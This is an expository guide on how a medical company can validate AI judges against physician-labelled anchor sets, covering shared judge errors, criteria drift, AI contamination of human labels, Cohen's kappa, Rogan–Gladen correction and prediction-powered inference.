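The same thing can happen when the judging prompt mirrors the prompt that generated the answer. Suppose the company's engineers tell a model to write accurate, complete replies, then ask a model whether the replies are accurate and complete. The judge has much the same knowledge and instructions as the writer, so it will tend to approve the writer's replies. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns that this failure is easy to miss because the scores are high.

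The post also argues that no improvement to the prompt can fix the problem. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, since Umbrela agreed well with people when few of the systems it judged used anything like it. But a judge validated on one set of systems may stop working when developers build that judge, or something similar, into the next set.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

A contradiction proves that at least one of a judge's verdicts is wrong, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE, because reversing the order of two answers does not change which is longer, and lengths always form a consistent ranking.

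Feng and colleagues reply that, in practice, more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the thirteen judges, SAGE results correlated at about 0.8 with accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels, and at about 0.9 with accuracy on RewardBench 2. This is good evidence that SAGE can help a company shortlist judges, but it comes from labeled benchmarks. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because AI models supplied some of its labels, so the higher correlation is partly circular.

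An AI judge can be highly consistent and still be very inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed closely with each other. The more consistent judge was the less accurate one, with an average error of about 28 points. Both judges were far weaker than current frontier models, so the gap between consistency and accuracy may differ in size for frontier models.

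AI judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33). The annotators hardly agreed on how comprehensive the reasoning was, so their average is an unreliable standard too.

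*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) is closer to the company's situation. Four judges from different providers graded 50 medical items, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so a majority vote among them would not correct the leniency.

### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement is more informative than agreement in one respect, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on the same reply, one of them must be wrong, whatever errors they share elsewhere. People can therefore use a panel's disagreements to choose which items to review. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the 681 disputed pairs, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A person who reviewed every disputed pair would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, but would have had to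 read two-thirds of the material. Disagreement can also help locate faulty criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that the criteria on which judges often disagreed were more prone to self-preference.

Shared errors are much harder to find this way. In the example where three judges fail together on 5% of replies, the majority is wrong on 576 of the 10,000 replies. The judges disagree on about 1,420 replies, but those include only 75 of the mistakes. The other 501 are in unanimous verdicts, so the company also needs people to read a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

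## Building a set of human labels to check the evaluator against

The medical company can end its chain of checks with an anchor set only if the physicians' labels deserve more trust than the AI judge's verdicts. If the physicians label carelessly or copy from an AI model, the company has paid for labels that it has no more reason to trust than the verdicts.

### Defining the criterion

The company must first decide what the physicians will judge. "Would a patient who followed this reply suffer avoidable harm?" is a better question than "Is this reply good?", which is so vague that one physician may fail a reply for a wrong dose and another for a cold tone. Adding a few examples of borderline replies makes the better question clearer still.

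People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also find out what their criteria are by grading, so even a careful criterion tends to change once they use it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the work of a model that extracted names from tweets. Some added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not imagined, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. The researchers named this criteria drift.

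Drift in grading criteria shows up when people return to their early labels and want to change them. Trying to stay consistent can hide it. One participant gave failing grades to outputs that did not seem bad, only to match earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behavior, and a new model behaves differently. But the researchers had supplied the task, and physicians applying familiar clinical standards may drift less.

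The usual remedy is a pilot in which the physicians label perhaps 50 replies, discuss them and rewrite the criterion. The company then throws the pilot labels away and freezes the wording. If the wording has to change later, the physicians must relabel the replies they labelled under the old version. The company should also ask why each change seemed necessary. Moving from "all" to "most" may reflect a better understanding of the task, or it may mean the physicians have got used to the model's faults.

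Having an AI model rewrite the guidelines doesn't solve the problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the grading guidelines of three benchmarks without seeing any human labels. Five AI judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Expert wording does seem to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that judges on one benchmark were about 27% more accurate when experts' criteria replaced AI-written ones.

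### Drawing the sample

The physicians should label replies drawn at random from those the judge will grade. Engineers often have a tidier collection, such as their own test questions, but a judge that does well on those may do badly on replies to real patients. Language is a common source of mismatch. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tend to overtrust AI judges outside English, often after validating them in only a few languages, so a company with Spanish-speaking patients needs labels on Spanish replies.

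A random sample may contain very few emergencies, so the company might draw extra replies from rare but important groups. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research ethics, had three people label 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing a request. Agreement among the people, and between people and AI judges, was lowest on the covert requests, which a single overall figure would have hidden.

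A sample with chosen proportions no longer shows how common each error is. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used images on which its model had made eight misses and seven false alarms, and notes that this balance prevents the set from showing whether the model generally tends to miss disease. A company that oversamples emergencies must therefore weight each group by its real share when it calculates the judge's error rates.

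### Choosing and qualifying the labelers

People's descriptions of their own skill are a poor guide to how well they label. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowd workers, people recruited online for small tasks, to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for people recruited locally, although the pilot was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

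Real credentials do not guarantee accurate labels either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists had published in the relevant fields and chose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers knew, usually because they had planted an error. The specialists got only 60.8% of these right, despite reporting high confidence. About four-fifths of the hidden claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists therefore failed mainly by accepting false claims.

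The task was very hard, and verifying one claim can take hours. Reading a short medical reply is easier, but the company can test physicians the same way, by hiding replies with a known error among the real ones. It can then give more time or training to those who miss too many errors.

### Keeping AI out of the labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much labelers shift toward an AI model's labels when they see those labels first. In the experiment, 410 crowd workers, in groups of five, labeled the themes in 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Without suggestions, the majority in each group chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen overall. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI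 did not prevent this shift.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies a label wrongly or misses one. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The assisted workers were no faster, but they felt more confident and agreed with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Agreement among labelers is normally a sign of quality, so a contaminated anchor set can look better than a clean one.

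Medical images leave less room for interpretation than themes in conversations do. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* still measured over-reliance, in which people agreed with the AI when it was wrong, at 15.6%, or 11.4% after ambiguous images were excluded. In every remaining case, the AI had missed disease, according to an independent panel's labels, and the person agreed with it. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that estimates moved toward the AI's advice whether the advice would help or harm.

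The best safeguard is for physicians to record their verdicts before they see an AI's. The University of New Hampshire cites a 2024 experiment in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. It also warns that grading long answers unaided against a complicated rubric is tedious and inconsistent. It proposes that experts list the facts a good answer needs and have an AI model look for them. People would still decide which facts matter, but someone would have to check whether the model finds them correctly.

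Labelers can also use AI themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarizing task. More recent rates differ widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people in each group, and looked for signs such as copied questions and pasted answers. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in 2025 and found that about 9% had outsourced answers despite measures to deter them.

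A study funded by Prolific found much less. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, objected that Prolific had a financial interest and that outsiders could not test its detection tool. The tool may also miss people who paste in an answer or two, because Prolific validated it on surveys that chatbots had completed from start to finish.

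Several safeguards have some evidence behind them:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a group of 50 on Prolific who had received this request, compared with 8% of those who had not. With such small groups, the difference could be chance.
- **Making AI harder to use.** *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that requests and obstacles such as disabled copying and pasting cut use by about half, from around 30%. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of workers still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.
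- **Checking comprehension.** In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading question, compared with 90.9% of the others. This is surprising, since the chatbots the researchers tried could answer it. The suspected users may have clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

Researchers often notice AI-written answers only by eye. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed an AI had written. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

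These studies concern written answers, where pasted text leaves a trace. A physician who asks a chatbot in another window and then clicks "fail" leaves almost no trace, and none of the studies measured how often this happens. The temptation exists, because many physicians already use AI for medical questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, one such tool. ProfBench, a set of professional tasks, forbids its 38 experts to use any AI help, but a company may want to enforce such a rule. It can have physicians label on supervised computers, or include replies that popular models are known to misjudge and check which physicians make the same mistakes.

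### Measuring disagreement

At least two physicians should label each reply without consulting each other. The share of replies on which they agree can be misleading, because people who pass nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two physicians each pass 80% of the replies. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then

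kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5,

which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The physicians in *JHealthBench-L*, who judged single rubric criteria, had a kappa of 0.51. The labelers in *SciIntBench*, who made a simpler decision, reached 0.85 to 0.89.

A low kappa shows that the labelers disagree, but not why. The criterion may be vague, a labeler may be careless, or the physicians may genuinely disagree. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, since physicians can share a blind spot or rely on the same chatbot.

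### When experts disagree for good reasons

HealthBench provides unusually good data on physicians' disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 29,511 cases from it, each pairing a model's reply with one criterion, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement was not caused by a few eccentric graders. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between.

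The type of uncertainty also mattered. Where the patient's question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine itself has no settled answer, the odds were practically unchanged, perhaps because physicians can agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. The company could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying missing facts such as the patient's age, but probably only a little, since missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

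Clarification won't resolve every disagreement. Suppose a patient reports mild chest discomfort after exercise. One physician fails every reply that doesn't send the patient to an emergency room, while another thinks replies that do so cause needless visits and fear. Both know the evidence but accept different levels of risk, so further reading won't produce the correct label.

The company can settle such a case by having someone with the authority set a policy on how cautious the replies should be, which then becomes part of the criterion. Otherwise, it should keep both labels and count the judge as correct if it matches either physician. The engineers can then check whether the judge disagrees with physicians more than physicians disagree with each other. Taking a majority vote is simpler, but it makes a 2–1 split look the same as a unanimous verdict. Dropping disputed replies is worse,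 because it makes almost any judge look better, and the judge will have to evaluate such replies in use.

### Adjudicating and holding the set back

Many disputes have a right answer that one physician missed. A third physician can settle these by reading the reply and both physicians' reasons, without seeing the AI judge's verdict. In *JHealthBench-L*, the adjudicated labels matched one physician's with an F1 of 0.858 and the other's with 0.898, averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts. Using either physician's labels alone would have held the AI graders to a somewhat different standard.

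In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), two people were supposed to relabel items on which at least one of two AI judges seemed to be wrong, but Claude Fable 5.1 replaced the second person. A human adjudicator reviewed only the items on which the person and Claude disagreed, so any mistake they both made went unreviewed. The paper acknowledges that Claude may fail in the same ways as the judges, so its agreement with the person is not independent evidence.

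Finally, the company has to keep part of the set hidden from the people and programs it is meant to test. If the engineers try 30 prompts and keep the one that best matches the physicians, some of that match will be luck, so they should measure the judge on labels they did not see while tuning it. *Agreement Without Alignment* used 20% of its material for development and 80% for evaluation, and kept all items from the same article or conversation in the same part. The researchers extracted the human labels for the evaluation part only after fixing everything else. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarize clinical evidence, goes further and commits to a sample and an analysis before any physician has graded an answer.

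The labels must also stay out of the training data of both the model and the judge. The company can't be sure of this with public labels, because anyone can train on them. A leak shows up when a judge does much better on the old set than on newly labeled replies, so the company should budget for some new labels with every major release.

### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries to create HealthBench, released in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The set contains 5,000 conversations, some generated by AI and some written by people trying to make models fail. They span 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies.

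To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from 186 of the physicians, usually two for each case. GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.709 against them, averaged over the "met" and "not met" verdicts. *MeditronFO* calculated 0.672 for physicians measured against each other, and 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

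This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but it is not interchangeable with them. One physician may notice a dangerous drug interaction that another overlooks, but if GPT-4.1 tends to overlook it, it will do so in thousands of replies. The test also covered only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so users have to assume that the grader does about as well on the tens of thousands written for particular conversations.

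The successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, each with a physician-written rubric (*InclusionMed*, 2026). It adjusts scores for length because longer answers can influence automatic graders. OpenAI released it alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians and reported that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Physicians still set the standard by writing the rubrics, even though their own answers score lower.

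### Letting an AI challenge the labels

If experts miss as many errors as the specialists in DeepFact did, a fixed anchor set will count some of a judge's correct answers as mistakes. Huang and colleagues propose a protocol called audit-then-score. It starts with labels from experts, each with a written reason. An AI model then checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence and an argument, and an auditor compares them with the original reason. If the AI has the better case, the auditor changes the label. The researchers then score the AI against the revised labels.

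In the researchers' experiment, experts audited three successively stronger AI systems. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by some of the researchers, attributes the gain to auditing being easier than labeling, since an auditor compares two finished arguments while a labeler has to find the evidence and build one.

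Before they saw the AI's arguments in the first audit, the experts were wrong on 56 of the 143 hidden claims. The AI was right on 40 of those 56, and the experts accepted its correction on 32 of the 40. On 23 other claims, the experts were right and the AI was wrong, and the experts switched to the AI's answer on only 4. This is much better than the blind agreement found in some other studies, possibly because the experts had already worked out their own answers.

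On the remaining 16 claims, the experts and the AI were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. This is a weakness of the method itself, because a shared mistake usually produces no disagreement to review, as with a panel of AI judges. The accuracy figures also come mostly from planted errors, so an expert who became more suspicious of every claim would have scored better too.

Reviewing only disagreements also favors the AI being tested. Its score rises whenever the auditor agrees with it, while the mistakes it shares with the labels still count as correct. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, the estimated accuracy of Huang and colleagues' fact-checker rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after they reviewed its disagreements with the labels. Many of those labels may well have been wrong, but such a review can hardly lower the score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* partly addresses this by including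 a control sample of items on which the judges and the labels agree.

Audit-then-score therefore repairs an anchor set only while some check outside the AI's influence can show whether the changes are improvements. In the experiment, the hidden claims and the human auditors provided that check. For future updates, Huang and colleagues plan to rely mainly on AI auditors, with experts checking periodically and re-auditing when more than 5% of the verdicts have changed (about 47 in a set of 944 claims). They chose this limit because repeated updates could gradually fit the labels to the habits of the AI systems involved.

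The medical company could use the protocol more conservatively by keeping the physicians' original blind labels, letting only physicians approve changes, and reporting the judge's score against both the original and revised labels. If the score rises only on the revised labels, physicians who have not seen the judge's arguments should relabel some of the replies whose labels changed. The company should also test the judge on new replies, whose labels the judge has had no chance to challenge.

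## Measuring the evaluator's errors and correcting the scores

Once the physicians have labeled an anchor set, the company runs its AI judge on the same replies and compares the verdicts. Suppose the physicians passed 100 of the replies and failed 100:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians pass (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Physicians fail (100) | 40 | 60 |

Raw agreement is 155 of 200 replies, or 77.5%. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is (0.775 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The judge's sensitivity, the share of good replies that it passes, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of bad replies that it rejects, is 60%.

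### Why high agreement can mislead

Raw agreement depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If 95% of the replies were good, the same judge would agree with the physicians about 93% of the time, because there would be few bad replies, which it handles poorly. Kappa would fall to about 0.44. Sensitivity and specificity would not change, as long as the judge treated good and bad replies as before.

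On that mix, a judge that passed everything would reach 95% agreement, but its kappa would be zero. It would also give every model a score of 100%, so it could not rank them. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends measuring a judge by the average of its sensitivity and specificity. This judge would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a skilled judge can also rank models wrongly. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and no answer key, so engineers use the judge's own answers as the key. The judge is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 more. Model A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, which the judge marks as correct, so A scores 95. Model B shares only 5 and scores 85. The judge's verdicts are 80% accurate for both models,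 yet B, the better model, scores ten points lower.

Real models also miss some questions that their judge gets right, so a complete reversal of the ranking is unlikely. But Dorner and colleagues found that the ranking was badly out of order when Llama 3 70B scored the ten leading models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama itself answered 79% of the questions correctly.

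In the worst case, a judge with 95% agreement can overstate one model's score by five points and understate another's by five. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than ten points apart. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% on each.

### Correcting a pass rate

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. If the company knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the score directly. The judge's passes consist of good replies that it rightly passes and bad replies that it wrongly passes:

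observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Suppose the judge in the table passes 74% of the company's 10,000 replies. Then

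true rate = (0.74 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.55 = 0.618, or about 62%.

The judge's score was 12 points too high. This judge overstates true rates below about 89% and understates higher ones. It also shrinks the differences between models, so two models whose true rates are ten points apart get scores only 5.5 points apart.

The 62% is uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity come from only 100 replies each. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

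variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed rate over *n* replies, *t* is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity, *b* is the specificity, and the anchor set has *m*₁ good replies and *m*₀ bad ones. The first term is tiny when the judge has graded 10,000 replies, so it can be left out here. The second is 0.00035 and the third 0.00018. Dividing their sum by 0.55² gives a variance of 0.00176, so the standard error is about 4.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 54% to 70%.

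The company might have done better without the judge. If the physicians had labeled 200 replies drawn at random and passed 62% of them, the interval would have run from about 55% to 69%. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the true rate must not be too far from 50%.

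None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction worked well in repeated trials on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

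This correction works even when the anchor set has a different share of good replies from the material the judge grades, but the judge's error rates on good replies and on bad ones must stay the same. A new model can change those rates. Suppose the company's next version also deserves 62%, but its mistakes are subtler, so the judge's specificity drops to 50%. The judge now passes 78%, and the correction with the old figures gives 69%. The raw score has risen by four points and the corrected score by seven, although the new version is no better.

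*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this problem to the formula's denominator, since dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. The company should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model it compares.

Lee and colleagues also treat the human verdicts as the truth and assume that someone has already resolved any disagreements. The corrected 62% therefore estimates the share of outputs the physicians would pass, including any with a dangerous drug interaction that they overlook.

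### Reading a real audit

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, tested AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer. To check it, the researchers drew 225 answers that it had passed and 225 that it had failed, and had people label them without seeing its verdicts. The people rejected 22 of the passes and accepted 9 of the fails. The agreement was therefore

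(450 − 22 − 9) / 450 = 419 / 450 = 93.1%,

with a kappa of 0.86.

The audit seems to give the sensitivity as well. People accepted 216 answers in total, and the judge had passed 207 of them, or 96%. But this percentage depends on the researchers' decision to draw equal numbers of passes and fails. Sampling by verdict measures predictive values, which are the shares of the judge's passes and fails that are correct. Here they are about 90% for passes and 96% for fails. (The published table contains 229 passes and 221 fails instead of 225 of each, which hardly affects these figures.)

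Calculating sensitivity from predictive values also requires the judge's pass rate across the whole benchmark, which was roughly 41% across the five models tested. Of every 1,000 answers, the judge passed about 410, of which about 371 were correct, and failed about 590, of which about 24 were correct. It therefore passed about 371 of 395 correct answers, a sensitivity of 94%. If it had passed only 10% of answers with the same predictive values, the sensitivity would have been about 71%, because the few wrongly failed answers in the sample would represent many more in the benchmark.

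The same calculation puts the models' true average at about 39.5%, close to the judge's average of 41%. The audit is less informative about the ranking because, although it covered 90 answers from each model, the published results break down the errors by annotator, not by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was both the judge and one of the five models, so it may have been more lenient toward its own answers without the audit showing it.

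Only one person read each answer, so the audit also can't show whether 0.86 is as high as the agreement between people. *SciIntBench* allows that comparison. Its two AI judges had kappas of 0.857 and 0.868 against the consensus of its human labelers, within the range for pairs of those labelers. The judges agreed with each other more closely, at 0.942, though on a larger set of responses. Shared errors could explain the closer agreement.

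### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have another way to combine a few human labels with many AI verdicts, called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's average over all replies + average of (human − judge) on the anchor set.

Suppose the judge passes 74% of the 10,000 replies. On a random anchor set of 200, the judge passes 75% and the physicians pass 63%. The physicians' rate is 12 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 74 − 12 = 62%. The physicians' labels alone would have given 63%. The judge passed a slightly higher share of the anchor set than of all the replies, which suggests that those 200 were a little better than the rest, and the method adjusts for this.

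For *N* replies graded only by the judge and *n* replies also labeled by people, the variance is

variance = Var(judge) / *N* + Var(human − judge) / *n*.

With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate would be Var(human) / *n*. The first term nearly disappears when *N* is large, so the judge saves labels if the human-minus-judge difference, which is zero whenever the two agree, varies less than the human verdicts do. For the judge in the example, the variance of the difference is 0.169, compared with 0.236 for the human verdicts, so 200 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 280 without it.

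When nearly all replies are good, human verdicts hardly vary, and a few mistakes by the judge can make the estimate worse than human labels alone. A later version, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as power tuning, adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. If *ρ* is the correlation between human and AI verdicts, each human label can be worth up to

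1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels used alone. In the example *ρ* is about 0.61, so 200 labels do the work of nearly 320.

When a judge agrees with people only moderately, its judgments often add little to human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If people and GPT-5.2 each chose the first answer half the time, the correlation between their choices would be about 0.37, and adding GPT-5.2's judgments to 100 human labels would give only about the precision of 115 human labels alone.

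Prediction-powered inference also treats the human label as correct, but its anchor set must resemble the full collection more closely, including in its share of good replies. On the anchor set of 100 good and 100 bad replies, the average difference is −17.5 points, which would turn the judge's 74% into 56.5% instead of 62%. The company should therefore use the Rogan–Gladen formula if it chose the mix of good and bad replies itself, and prediction-powered inference if it drew the replies at random.

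### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also studied how many human labels any such method could save. They proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly drawn labels, no unbiased method can be more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The number of labels saved therefore depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the correct ones.

Their main theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right on its tasks. In that case *ρ*² cannot exceed one half, so debiasing can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited AI verdicts.

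Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 questions incorrectly, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the answers. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 bad answers but also flags 100 good ones. Half its flags are then false, *ρ*² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. In the worst case, the judge passes every answer. Its verdicts are still 90% accurate, but they contain no information about which answers are bad.

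Tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with expert ratings, fit the theorem. The best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report how confident it was, instead of just pass or fail, increased the savings, but they remained below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the better model on that test.

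The limit matters most for frontier models, because a new model is often better than every model available to judge it. Having the new model judge itself would not help if it used its own answers as the standard, since it would mark them all correct. The requirement also gets harder to meet as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, a judge must be right more than 98% of the time before debiasing can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

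But judging can be much easier than answering, and then the limit doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from 2 to 20. The LongDS-Bench judge had reference answers and was right about 94% of the time, while the models were right about 40% of the time. By the correlation formula, each human label there would be worth about four. A good rubric written by physicians might bring the medical company a similar benefit. Without one, a judge that knows no more medicine than the model it grades will probably save few labels.

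The theorem also applies to human evaluators. If a company uses cheap crowd workers to stand in for physicians, and the workers' labels are no more accurate than the model's answers, those labels can at best halve the number of labels needed from physicians.

### Separating bias from noise

Sensitivity and specificity don't explain why a judge disagrees with people. The judge might be consistently harsher, favor its own developer's models, or grade erratically. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for telling these causes apart. It uses a generalized linear model, a kind of regression that can handle pass-or-fail verdicts as well as numerical ratings.

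The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* says researchers can use a Bayesian regression to evaluate AI models and their graders at the same time. The regression predicts each score from a baseline plus separate effects for the grader, the AI model that wrote the answer, the question, and features such as length. It can also include an effect for each pairing of grader and model, which would show if a grader is unusually generous to one model. Because the analysis is Bayesian, each effect comes with a range of plausible values.

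In one example, people and AI graders scored answers from 1 to 10, and a standard measure of their agreement came out below zero, largely because the people gave systematically higher scores. Agreement rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average leniency. A company with this result could adjust the harsher graders' scores instead of replacing the graders. This adjustment would not have helped if the disagreement had been random.

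All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how common such biases are. The regression also can't show who is right. If the judge scores two points below the physicians, the judge may be too harsh or the physicians too lenient. Dubois and colleagues settle this by treating human scores as "a form of ground truth."

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a human rater

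A company may also want to know whether it can use the judge in place of one of its physicians. A fixed threshold for agreement is a poor test, since physicians often disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three human labelers and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three physicians label 100 replies. The company sets the first physician aside and checks, for each reply, whether the judge or that physician agrees better with the other two. The judge does at least as well on 88 replies and the physician does at least as well on 92, with ties counting for both, so the judge falls short by four points. Because the judge is much cheaper, the company may have decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to ten points. A statistical test then checks whether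 the true shortfall is likely to be within that allowance. The company repeats this for the other two physicians, and the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the three.

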